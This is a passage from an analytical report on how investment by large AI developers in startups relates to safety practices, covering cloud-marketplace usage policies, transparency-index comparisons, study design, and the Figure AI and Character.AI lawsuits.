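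Safety and commercial motives can also support the same rule. OpenAI explains its ban on training substitute models partly by arguing, reasonably, that a new model can acquire an old one's abilities without its safeguards. The ban also protects OpenAI from competitors, and it makes no general exception for a new model with better safeguards than OpenAI's own.

### When a cloud company sells the model

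A startup with cloud credits has a good reason to get its model from the cloud company instead of the model's developer. Anthropic makes a large share of its sales through cloud marketplaces. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, runs one of these marketplaces, Bedrock, which offers models from many developers.

Anthropic remains the seller of Claude on Bedrock. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces the contract customers accept, and the usage policy clause in that contract matches the one in Anthropic's direct contract. The same rules on misuse therefore apply to Bedrock customers and direct customers, whatever parity terms Amazon and Anthropic negotiated.

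Customers must also complete a form about their intended use before they first use an Anthropic model on Bedrock. AWS kept this requirement when it announced immediate access to models from most other developers (*Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models*, 2025). The form is a small requirement, but it does make startups describe their products.

Amazon adds its own rules through a responsible AI policy that covers other companies' models as well as Amazon's (AWS, 2025). A customer that uses AI for decisions affecting people's health, rights or safety must assess the risks and provide "appropriate human oversight, testing, and other use case-specific safeguards". If the doctors'-notes startup bought Claude through Amazon, it could therefore take on an explicit duty to test. AWS can ask for information about compliance, but the policy neither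 requires customers to submit test results routinely nor sets a standard for the tests.

Amazon also monitors the use of models on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may use automated systems to look for breaches of its own rules and those of the models' developers. It can question customers and suspend their access to one model or to the whole marketplace. For two recent Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS generally keeps all inputs and outputs for up to 30 days for automated checks, and its staff may read what the checks flag. For OpenAI's proprietary models, it keeps only flagged traffic. Some customers can obtain exemptions.

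AWS does not share the inputs and outputs it retains with the models' developers. If the checks flag a startup for producing fraudulent emails, only Amazon has the evidence, even though the startup has broken Anthropic's policy. Amazon would lose cloud revenue by suspending the startup, and as a shareholder in Anthropic it also benefits when more people use Claude. But a public scandal would hurt both companies. The arrangement extends Anthropic's safety norm to its investor's customers but leaves much of the enforcement to Amazon.

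Google Cloud has divided the work of monitoring differently. Under the March 2024 terms for customers using Claude there, Anthropic received data such as the volume of use, which it could use to monitor compliance, but not the customers' text (Anthropic, 2024). A sudden jump in volume might point to a stolen account, but it would not reveal whether a chatbot had failed to tell users that it was an AI. Google's *Abuse monitoring* (2025) describes checks for breaches of Google's own policies. A startup could therefore break a rule that only Anthropic has without either company noticing.

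Even for Google's own models, the rules can depend on where a startup buys the model as well as on which model it uses. Google states that its Gemini API terms do not govern direct use of its cloud services. The bans in those terms on clinical use and on products for under-18s therefore do not automatically apply to a startup that uses Gemini through Google Cloud, though its cloud contract may have other limits.

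### What equity adds to a customer contract

Suppose OpenAI's second fund, which reportedly invests OpenAI's own money, is choosing among startups that make software for drafting doctors' notes. Four of these startups might end up in the following positions.

| Startup | Usage policy that binds it | What OpenAI can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Funded by OpenAI, uses OpenAI's model | OpenAI's | Suspend access, or use any rights in the investment contract |
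| Funded by OpenAI, uses Claude | Anthropic's | Use any rights in the investment contract |
| Not funded by OpenAI, uses OpenAI's model | OpenAI's | Suspend access |
| Not funded by OpenAI, runs a downloaded model on its own computers | None from a model supplier, apart from any conditions in the model's licence | Nothing |

If OpenAI invests in a startup that uses Claude, the investment does not by itself extend OpenAI's usage policy to the startup. OpenAI could extend the policy through the investment contract, for example by requiring the startup to follow it whichever model it used. That requirement would have the same problems as any safety covenant. The Anthology Fund's public terms do not include such a requirement.

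If a startup already uses OpenAI's model, an equity investment from OpenAI might make it easier to get advice, early warnings and exceptions. OpenAI can exempt specific partners from some of its rules based on the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's promises to comply. It does not list investment among these factors, but a founder whose company it partly owns would presumably find it easier to get a meeting. Permissions already written into customers' agreements also continue to apply under OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

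Equity can also make a suspension more expensive for the provider. If the doctors'-notes startup were worth $300 million and paid OpenAI $2 million a year for its model, cutting it off would cost OpenAI, without a stake, at most $2 million in annual sales. If OpenAI owned a tenth of the startup and it collapsed without the model, OpenAI would also lose shares worth $30 million. It might still act to protect its reputation, but it would have much more reason to accept an excuse or allow another month to fix the problem.

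The size of that conflict depends on who holds the shares. OpenAI put no money into its first fund and Anthropic puts no cash into the Anthology Fund, so either could suspend one of those startups without losing an investment of its own. A developer that invests directly gains more ways to influence a startup, but it may be less willing to use suspension, the strongest one it already had.

### Switching to another model

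The threat of suspension deters a startup only if losing access to the model would hurt its business. Suppose a startup earns $500,000 a month and would need three months to rebuild its product on another model. A suspension would cost it $1.5 million in revenue. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the provider will catch a breach and suspend it, the expected loss is $300,000, so spending $50,000 to follow the rule makes financial sense.

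Now suppose the startup designed its software to let it change models in two days. A suspension would cost it about $33,000, and the expected loss would fall to less than $7,000. If it considered only money, the startup would break the rule. These figures are invented, and they leave out the founder's conscience, the law and the customers' reaction. Still, the ability to switch quickly protects a startup from an unreliable supplier and also reduces what it would lose by breaking that supplier's safety rules.

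A startup that moves to another leading provider usually has to accept another detailed usage policy. Switching to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may remove most of the rules. AWS's Bedrock service offers both kinds of model, so a startup using it can switch without changing cloud provider. For the open-weight models Kimi (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) and Qwen (from Alibaba), AWS applies only its own terms and the developer's licence. For OpenAI's open-weight models, it also applies a usage policy.

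A startup that swapped Claude for Kimi on Bedrock would no longer have to follow Anthropic's policy for that work. It would still have to follow Amazon's shorter rules, including the duty to test products used for important decisions about people, and Amazon could still monitor it. If the startup then downloaded the model and ran it on its own computers, Amazon's rules and monitoring would no longer apply either. The model's licence would still apply, but its developer could not cut off the startup's access or see what it was doing.

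Providers' bans on training competing models may push some startups toward open-weight models. A young company can build its first product on Claude or an OpenAI model, but as it grows it may want its own model that is cheaper and better suited to its customers. It generally can't train a competing model on the leading providers' outputs without permission, but it can start from an open-weight model if the licence allows. The startups most likely to do this have the money and engineers to train models, and they are also likely to have the most users.

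An investor keeps some influence after a startup switches to another developer's model, because the investor's shares and contractual rights do not depend on which model the startup uses. Equity could therefore matter most for safety after the startup stops being the investor's customer. But the investor would have to negotiate the necessary rights before the switch, when its usage policy still applies and a separate covenant seems unnecessary.

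### Access with conditions attached

Startups that want access to restricted abilities have a stronger reason to accept a developer's conditions. For example, a startup that looks for weaknesses in hospitals' computer networks needs help that closely resembles help with an attack. Anthropic permits this work if it is lawful and the system's owner has authorised it, but its automatic safeguards may still block some requests. The startup can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards. Anthropic offers a similar programme for the life sciences.

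Each programme has its own eligibility criteria. Anthropic's general policy does not list them or offer credits to those admitted, but it makes clear that applicants must qualify, whereas ordinary customers do not have to qualify for each sensitive use. OpenAI's exceptions for approved partners are broadly similar. They may require written terms, and they cover only the approved partner, use and conditions. A security startup with permission to test one kind of system could not assume that it had permission to test others.

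The developer can therefore check a company before giving it dangerous abilities, instead of waiting for monitoring to find a problem. It also keeps its leverage longer than an investor who pays in stages, because it can still withdraw access years later. Anthropic's general terms let it suspend a customer that breaks the usage policy, and OpenAI warns that customers who get around its safeguards may lose access or face other penalties.

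A developer could add credits to such a programme and release them monthly, each time the startup showed that the owners of the systems it tested had agreed to the testing. Ordinary credits give the developer less control. Anthropic has separate terms for credits, but a startup that spends them must follow the same usage policy as one that pays cash.

Small credits can buy only a little extra safety work. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the $25,000 in credits that Anthropic gives each startup in the Anthology Fund covers about six and a half weeks of that engineer's time, so a founder would be better off refusing the credits than accepting a condition that took two months of an engineer's work. Access to a model that finds weaknesses no other model can find might be worth far more, and a startup might accept much stricter conditions to get it. It would have less reason to accept them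 once a downloadable model could do the same work.

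## Do funded startups do more about safety than other startups?

If investment spreads safety practices, startups funded by large AI developers should do more about safety than similar startups that raised money elsewhere. Part of what startups do about safety is easy to observe, because companies publish usage policies, test results and safety plans. Researchers have gathered such documents into three large datasets, but none records who invested in each company. To compare startups by investor, researchers would have to add that information from announced funding rounds.

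### What the datasets record

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that build large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions about whether they disclose information such as how they enforce their usage policies or which outsiders tested a model before release. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies could then submit corrections, which raised the average score by almost ten points, to 41 out of 100.

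Frontier safety frameworks, such as G42's, set out how a developer will test for and control severe dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 deliberately demanding criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored only 54 per cent.

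*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It has 45 entries for each agent, including the developer's parent company and market value. Eight of these entries concern safety. Across all 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. They found third-party testing for only three agents.

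All three datasets measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues noted that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Written policies are still some evidence of what companies do. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) reports that startups with ethical AI policies were more likely to seek expert advice and to look for more diverse training data, although the startups supplied this information themselves.

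The datasets also leave out most of the startups that matter here. Harvey and Cursor, two of the OpenAI Startup Fund's best-known investments, were among the 95 candidates for the agent index, but the index excludes products limited to one field, such as legal analysis or coding. The other two datasets cover only companies that build models. A company like the imaginary doctors'-notes startup would not appear in any of the three.

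### Startups with and without a large developer's money

The table covers 11 startups that appear in the transparency index, the study of safety frameworks, or both. It groups them by whether any of the six large AI developers had announced an investment in them by the time of scoring. "Monitoring" is the startup's score on seven indicators about what happens after release, including whether it discloses incidents and gives outsiders a way to report flaws.

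| Startup | Investor among the six | Transparency score | Published risk tests at release | Monitoring | Safety framework score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google | 46 | Yes | 57% | 34% |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 35 | Yes | 71% | 33% |
| AI21 Labs | Google | 66 | Yes | 71% | Not assessed |
| Mistral | Microsoft | 18 | No | 43% | None published |
| G42 | Microsoft | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | 24% |
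| Magic | CapitalG, a fund of Google's parent company | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | 11% |
| Inflection AI | Microsoft | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | None published |
| Writer | None known | 72 | No | 86% | Not assessed |
| DeepSeek | None known | 32 | No | 0% | None published |
| Midjourney | None known | 14 | No | 0% | Not assessed |
| Cohere | None known | Declined to take part | Not scored | Not scored | 8% |

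The table omits usage policies because they do not distinguish the two groups. All 13 companies in the transparency index disclose which uses they permit and prohibit, so having a usage policy is already normal among companies that build well-known models, whether or not they have a large investor.

The two groups score almost the same on overall transparency. The four scored startups with money from a large developer average 41, and the three without it average 39. But moving a single company can change this result. Google was only one of several investors in AI21 Labs, and if that startup were counted as unfunded, the average would be 33 for funded startups and 46 for the others. Wan and colleagues treat xAI as an established company because it now includes the social network X. Counting it as a startup without a large developer's money would instead lower the unfunded group's average from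 39 to 33.

The funded startups did better on risk testing. Three of the four published the results of risk tests when they released their models, and the same three named outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. None of the other three startups did either of these things. We would expect this pattern if investors encouraged testing, but it could also be chance. If three of the seven startups had published their results for reasons unrelated to funding, all three would be in the funded group about one time in nine. Anthropic and OpenAI were also concerned with AI safety from the start, and may have attracted large investors for reasons other than safety.

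Funded startups' safety frameworks scored higher than their investors', except for Magic's, which scored lower than Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's scored 34 per cent, compared with 20 for Google DeepMind's and 18 for Amazon's. OpenAI's scored 33 and G42's 24, while Microsoft, which invested in both, scored 18 for its own. A startup can't copy a provision that its investor's framework does not contain, so much of what is in the better frameworks must have come from somewhere else. G42, for example, had help from SaferAI, the nonprofit whose researchers later scored its framework.

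The dates also suggest that Amazon was not the source of Anthropic's framework. METR's *Published company policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first version of Anthropic's framework to September 2023. Amazon published its own in February 2025, well after it began investing in Anthropic. If either company influenced the other here, Anthropic probably influenced Amazon.

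Wan and colleagues also calculated how often each pair of companies got the same result on an indicator. If investors shaped what startups disclose, a startup should resemble its investors more than it resembles other companies. Anthropic matched Google on 77 of the 100 indicators and Amazon on 75, but it matched OpenAI, a competitor with no stake in it, on 85. AI21 Labs matched Google on 69 indicators and IBM, which had no known stake in it, also on 69. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so the resemblance between the two companies is consistent with staff carrying habits from one employer to the next.

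Two companies that disclose almost nothing will match on almost every indicator, which is a weakness of this method. Midjourney and xAI, which tied for the lowest score, matched on 88 indicators. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all scored between 35 and 46, so shared nondisclosure should affect comparisons among them to a roughly similar degree.

These results cover too few startups to settle the question. Researchers also chose the companies for their prominence rather than at random, and the companies then decided how far to cooperate. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74 per cent in 2024. Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Midjourney did not submit one, so the researchers had to search for their disclosures and may have missed some.

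The agent index has a different problem, which would probably affect any comparison of app startups. Nearly all of its agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If two startups build on Claude and only one is funded by a large developer, Anthropic's usage policy influences both, and a comparison would find no difference between them on the points the policy covers.

### How a selection effect can produce a gap

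A bigger sample would help, but even a large gap between funded startups and others would not be enough to show that the investors made a difference. Suppose researchers check the websites of 200 AI startups, including 40 that large developers have funded. They find a usage policy at 23 of the 40 funded startups (57.5 per cent) and 44 of the other 160 (27.5 per cent), a gap of 30 points.

The researchers then find out which startups sell to large corporations.

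| | Funded startups with a policy | Other startups with a policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large corporate customers | 21 of 30 (70%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 5 points |
| No large corporate customers | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 120 (15%) | 5 points |
| All startups | 23 of 40 (57.5%) | 44 of 160 (27.5%) | 30 points |

Funded startups are 30 percentage points more likely than others to have a published safety policy, mostly because more of them have large corporate customers. Three quarters of the funded startups have such customers, compared with a quarter of the others, and having them raises the chance of a published policy by 50 points in both groups. The difference in customers therefore accounts for 25 points of the gap, which leaves 5 that might be due to the investment. Perhaps the investors preferred startups that already sold to banks and hospitals, and these customers had asked for the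 policies.

Even the remaining 5 points are uncertain. Because each row has so few funded startups, the difference could be anywhere from about -12 to 22 points within the usual margin of error. The founders might also differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. For example, a founder who has worked in a hospital may be both more careful and better at winning investment.

Comparing only startups with similar customers can also hide a real effect of the investment. Suppose the investors introduced the startups to their large customers, as investors often do, and the startups wrote usage policies because those customers asked for them. The investment would then have caused the policies indirectly. If the investors were responsible for all of the difference in customers, the investment could explain the whole gap of 30 points. To find out whether the customers came through the investors,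 the researchers would need to know which customers each startup had before the deal.

The survey of AI startups by Bessen and colleagues, which linked written AI principles to ties with large technology firms, faces the same difficulty. *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that this link changed little after the researchers adjusted for size, region, earlier funding and whether a founder had an MBA. That makes it less likely that the link arose only because large firms chose bigger or richer startups. But the adjustment can't account for founders' attitudes to risk, which the researchers didn't measure.

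### A study that follows startups over time

A better study would track the same startups before and after their first investment from a large AI developer. Researchers would match each one with a startup that had raised a similar amount from ordinary venture firms in the same few months, had a similar product and customers, and used the same model supplier. Matching on the amount raised matters because any large sum makes safety work more affordable.

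Public archives keep old versions of websites, so the researchers could do much of this for past deals. They would record each startup's policies every three months, from a year before the deal until two years after it. The people judging the documents shouldn't know which startups received the investment.

Suppose that a year before the deal, 30 per cent of the startups in each group tell users how to report an incident. Two years after the deal, 55 per cent of the funded startups do, compared with 45 per cent of the matched ones. The share has risen by 25 percentage points in the funded group and 15 in the matched group, so the estimated effect of the investment is 10 points. The 15-point rise in the matched group reflects whatever affected both groups, such as new laws or a well-publicised accident.

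This calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the investment. Records from the year before the deal provide a partial check. If the funded startups were already adding policies faster than the others, the investors may have been choosing startups that were already becoming more careful. A burst of new policies in the last month before the deal would be harder to interpret, because a founder may update the website to impress an investor. Seeking the investment would then have led to the new policies, though perhaps without much change in practice.

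The researchers could learn more from the wording of the policies. If a startup's usage policy began to repeat unusual phrases from its investor's policy soon after the deal, that would be much better evidence of the investor's influence than a new policy alone. They would still have to rule out other sources for the phrases. For example, any startup can copy METR's free sample safety framework for companies whose models are not at the frontier. A startup that uses Claude might also repeat Anthropic's wording because it is a customer.

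Documents would still miss decoupling, so an independent evaluator could run the same tests on every product. For the doctors'-notes companies, it could play 200 recorded consultations to each product and count the made-up drugs in the notes. Interviews would help to explain the results. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) used interviews with founders of early-stage American startups to examine how they comply with or resist outside pressure. Its sample included additional startups chosen because they faced pressure from funders or from regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration. A study of investors would need to consider both kinds of pressure, since a startup can face them at the same time.

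Simple before-and-after comparisons of transparency index scores can be misleading. Microsoft invested in Mistral in early 2024, and Mistral's score fell from 55 that year to 18 in 2025. Google invested in AI21 Labs in 2023, and AI21's score rose from 25 that year to 66 in 2025. These two cases point to opposite conclusions about whether a large investor makes a startup more secretive. The scores are also hard to compare across years because Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the indicators for 2025, leaving only nine unchanged. Mistral had also stopped submitting its own report, and the average score for all companies fell by 17 points in the same year.

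Sample size would also be a problem. With 40 startups in each group, a single comparison of percentages would reliably detect only gaps of about 30 percentage points or more. Detecting a 5-point gap would take roughly 1,600 startups in each group. The OpenAI Startup Fund had made at least 16 investments by 2024, so a study would have to combine many funds and programmes, and could still miss a modest effect. Measuring the same startups repeatedly would reduce the number needed, but probably not to the number in one fund.

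The investors could run a much better study. Menlo Ventures, for example, knows which applicants to the Anthology Fund narrowly missed selection, and could compare them with those that were narrowly selected. The two groups should be fairly similar, much as companies are on either side of a close shareholder vote. If a credit programme had more suitable applicants than places, its organisers could choose among them by lottery. Any later difference between winners and losers, beyond chance, would be an effect of the programme. A lottery for credits would not show the effect of equity investment, but nobody has comparable evidence on either credits or equity.

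### Governments, customers and other investors

*AI Startups and Ethics* (Impink, 2024), a set of slides on the same startup surveys, lists suppliers, customers and employees alongside investors as sources of pressure on startups. Governments add pressure through promises and laws. A matched comparison can account for pressures that affect funded and unfunded startups alike. Pressures that fall mainly on funded startups are a bigger problem, because their effects look like the effects of investment.

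**Government commitments.** G42 was one of 16 companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve of the 20 have done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not published one by late 2025, including Mistral and Inflection, both funded by Microsoft. Cohere and xAI published frameworks without any known investment from the six large developers. Whether a company made the Seoul promise therefore explains better than investment does whether it has a framework, although Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the summit.

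Mistral may well have a safety framework that the public can't see. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the most capable models to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. The code took effect in August 2025, and penalties under the law behind it were due to start a year later. A regulator may therefore know much more about a startup's safety plans than a researcher who relies on the startup's website.

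The code also provides an example of a selection effect. Companies that signed at least part of it scored 11 points higher on the transparency index than companies that did not. Wan and colleagues did not attribute this gap to the code, because it appeared midway through their work and nobody was yet enforcing it. More transparent companies seem to have been more willing to sign. Much of the gap also comes from IBM, which signed the code and scored 95. Without IBM, the gap falls to about 4 points.

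There is better evidence that the code changed what companies write. The code names harmful manipulation as a risk that developers should consider, and Google then added harmful manipulation to its safety framework. This overlap makes the code a likely source of the addition, just as phrases copied from an investor's safety policy would make the investor a likely source of a startup's policy.

**State laws.** California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The law defines these developers as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. Illinois has a similar law, which will also require independent audits. These laws are meant for companies like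 OpenAI and Anthropic, not for a ten-person startup with an app built on Claude.

The size thresholds could mislead a researcher who compares large startups with small ones. Money from Amazon or Microsoft helps a startup train bigger models and earn more revenue, and once the startup passes the thresholds, it has to publish a framework. The investment would then have led to the framework even if the investor never mentioned safety. The comparison is cleaner below the thresholds, because these laws don't require either the funded startup or its match to publish a framework.

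Older laws may already have affected smaller companies. In their results on AI principles, Bessen and colleagues singled out startups affected by privacy regulation and those that shared data with large technology firms. A startup that handles medical records has to think about privacy whoever its investors are, and it is also a natural partner for a large firm that wants to sell to hospitals.

**Customers.** Large companies often send a supplier a long security questionnaire before they buy its software. A startup that can't answer it may lose the sale, which is a more immediate threat than disappointing an investor. In the transparency index, companies that sell mainly to businesses average 68 points, compared with 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers and about 23 for those that serve mainly consumers. The gap between the first group and the other two is far larger than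 any gap between startups with and without a large developer's money.

Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want this information because they take on some of a model's risk when they build on it. That is plausible, but the business group has only four companies, and Amazon scored just 39. Another model developer declined to take part, saying this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a business focused on corporate customers.

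The agent index suggests that customers ask more about security than about other kinds of safety. Only 5 of its 30 agents had no documented compliance standards, such as certificates for information security, but 10 had no documented safety framework. Agents for businesses also lacked public information on 66 per cent of the safety entries, more than browser agents or chatbots did. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, has security certificates and has undergone penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, but HubSpot has not published the methods or results. A hospital's questionnaire might therefore lead the doctors'-notes startup to encrypt its recordings but not to check the notes for invented drugs.

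**Other investors.** In November 2023, 35 investment firms, including General Catalyst, Lux Capital and Bain Capital, signed voluntary commitments written by Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit coalition of investors and technology executives. Bloomberg's *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023) reported that the pledges covered gaining support for responsible AI within startups, forecasting its risks and benefits, and testing products for safety. Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023) reported that the coalition had consulted the US Commerce Department, where an official called such commitments "a bridge to regulation".

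Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview* described the coalition's document as a practical guide and "accountability mechanism" for startups and their investors, and argued that startups had not adequately adopted any of the existing initiatives. A note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance* (2024), suggested that signatories could push other firms to adopt similar rules.

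There seems to be no public account of whether the investors kept their promises. Outsiders cannot tell whether a signatory put the commitments into its contracts, mentioned them once to the founders it funded or forgot them. Inflection AI also signed the commitments. It later made the Seoul promise, but most of its staff had already left for Microsoft, and it did not publish a framework.

Two investor groups, Reframe Venture and ImpactVC, later worked with Project Liberty Institute to produce new guidance on the subject, which the institute describes in *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI*. The appeal is partly commercial, since nine in ten investors in the institute's *Pioneering VC Survey* saw a financial opportunity in products that make AI trustworthy.

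If some of the investors that signed the 2023 commitments kept them, the effect of investment by large AI developers would be harder to detect. A startup with no money from OpenAI or Google may have taken money from General Catalyst and written a usage policy at its request. A researcher who compared that startup with one funded by OpenAI or Google would find little difference between them, even if both investors had made their startups more careful.

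## What do lawsuits show about backers and safety failures?

A lawsuit can reveal safety decisions that a company would not publish. But a complaint gives only one side's account, and many cases settle before a court decides whether that account is true. Large AI developers had backed the startups in two recent disputes, one over a robot maker's dismissal of its head of product safety and the other over chatbots that allegedly harmed young users.

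### The safety plan at Figure AI

Figure AI builds humanoid robots for warehouses, factories and eventually homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Figure's spokesperson said the company had dismissed him for poor performance and called his claims "falsehoods", Gizmodo reported in *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*.

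Gruendel alleges that when he started in October 2024, Figure had no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. He says the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved a safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. In July 2025, he says, he tested how hard a robot could hit and calculated that the force was more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a steel refrigerator door and narrowly missed the employee standing next to it.

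Gruendel had presented a safety plan to two prospective investors, and he claims it helped persuade them to invest. He alleges that Figure "gutted" the plan in the month the funding round closed, according to VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired*. He warned the company's leaders that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent", Gizmodo reported.

Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, five weeks after a review that praised his work. According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a robotics blogger's account of the complaint, he says the company told him the reason was a "change in business direction". If he can prove the company said this, it will have to explain why it later gave the press a different reason. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the law firm DDG, explains that one of the California laws he relies on also presumes retaliation when an employer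 dismisses someone within 90 days of a safety complaint, though the employer can rebut this. There seems to be no public report of a ruling or settlement in the case.

### Who had invested in Figure, and when

On 29 February 2024, Figure announced a $675 million funding round at a valuation of $2.6 billion (Figure, 2024). The investors included Microsoft, the OpenAI Startup Fund and Nvidia, and Figure agreed to develop AI models with OpenAI. *Figure AI raises whopping $675M to commercialize humanoids* (Oitzman, 2024) also listed an Amazon fund, but Figure's announcement did not. The investors together bought about a quarter of the company at most, so the shares bought by Microsoft and the OpenAI fund were probably small.

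Figure ended its work with OpenAI in February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI* (2025), and Adcock said the company now built its models entirely in-house. So by Gruendel's July test, OpenAI could no longer threaten to withdraw from the joint work. Its main remaining link to Figure was the OpenAI Startup Fund's shares, unless the fund had sold them. There is no public sign that the fund or Microsoft asked about the robots' safety or knew of Gruendel's warnings.

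Figure (2025) announced its next round on 16 September, two weeks after it dismissed Gruendel. If his account is right, at least part of the round must have closed earlier. The announcement listed 11 investors, including Nvidia but not Microsoft or OpenAI, although Figure also thanked its existing investors for their "continued backing".

News accounts of the complaint do not name the two investors who saw the safety plan. The word "prospective" suggests they were new investors, which would exclude Microsoft and the OpenAI fund. Seven of the 11 investors on the 2025 list were not on the 2024 list, and none of those seven is among the six large AI developers. The case is therefore mainly evidence about how a startup treats new investors in general.

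### What the case would show if Gruendel proved it

If Gruendel's account is true, the investors' interest in safety helped produce a detailed plan, but that influence lasted only until they had committed their money. Unless investors write such a plan into the contract, the startup can usually change it the day after they invest. Even if the plan is in the contract, they would need to find out about the change, and in this case the person most likely to tell them was an employee who reported to the executives making it.

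An investor could reduce this problem by requiring the startup to give notice before it weakens the plan or dismisses its head of safety. This term would impose little burden and would not let the investor block a product, but it would help only if the investor wanted to act on bad news. Figure's valuation had risen fifteenfold since 2024, to $39 billion, so investors who bought shares then had a large paper gain to protect.

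Investors may also have made the robots less safe. According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, Gruendel alleges that Figure's leaders blocked some safeguards because the safeguards would have made the robot look less impressive to investors. So Figure may have both presented the safety plan and left out the safeguards to please investors. Investors encourage this when they ask for a safety plan but judge the company by its demonstrations.

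Gruendel could win without proving any of this about the investors. His claims concern his dismissal, and one of the laws he uses protects an employee who reasonably believes he is reporting a violation. A court could find that Figure punished him for warning about the robots without deciding whether it had misled anyone. The investors could sue too, but they would have trouble showing a loss while the company's value was rising.

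### Character.AI and Google

The founders of the chatbot startup Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, previously worked at Google on LaMDA, an early conversational model. They wanted to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and about a year later released their own chatbot app, in which users talk to invented characters or create new ones.

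This history comes from a complaint by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of heavy use of the app. She sued the startup, its founders and Google that October. *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises her allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage of the case.

In May 2023 Google began supplying the startup with cloud computing, including specialised AI chips, and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, five months after Sewell's death, Google licensed the startup's technology, rehired both founders and several key employees, and gave up the note, in a deal that Garcia valued at $2.7 billion.

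Shazeer and De Freitas left Google after it refused to release their chatbot, and they did not bring its caution about releasing one with them. People who change jobs often bring their old employer's habits, but those who leave because they find a company's safety rules too strict will spread its technical knowledge without those rules. A startup is an attractive place for them to go.

Garcia went further, alleging that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and protect Google's brand, before returning to Google in a deal that left behind "a shell of a company". A less sinister explanation is that the founders disagreed with Google and left, and their company later became a valuable cloud customer. Either way, Google ended up supporting a product similar to one it had thought too risky to release. No safety condition on that support appears in the judge's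 summary.

### How a backer could be liable

Google asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI and that investing in the company and providing services to it did not amount to aiding wrongdoing. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including claims based on two theories of how Google could be responsible for another company's product.

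The first theory is that Google made a component of the app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker substantially helps to build it into the product and this makes the product dangerous. Conway noted that Google would not be liable on this theory if the startup had merely used techniques that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips.

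The second theory is aiding and abetting, which requires that Google knew about the wrongdoing and gave substantial help, so carelessness is not enough. Garcia relied on internal reports in which Google employees had examined LaMDA's dangers, and Conway held that these could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman pointed out an obvious gap in this reasoning, which is that the startup might have fixed the problems after its founders left Google, and evidence of this could have defeated the claim later.

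Conway distinguished Google's alleged help from that of the social media companies in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). There, the US Supreme Court held that the companies did not aid a terrorist attack merely by providing services open to everyone that the Islamic State also used. Google's computing services, by contrast, were available only to sophisticated customers, and Google had allegedly tailored them to the startup's needs.

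Google's money mattered much less in these rulings than its computing and its knowledge. Conway rejected Garcia's argument that Google had unfairly profited from the licence by gaining access to models trained on users' conversations, finding this benefit too indirect. She let the claim continue only because Google might also have received the users' data itself.

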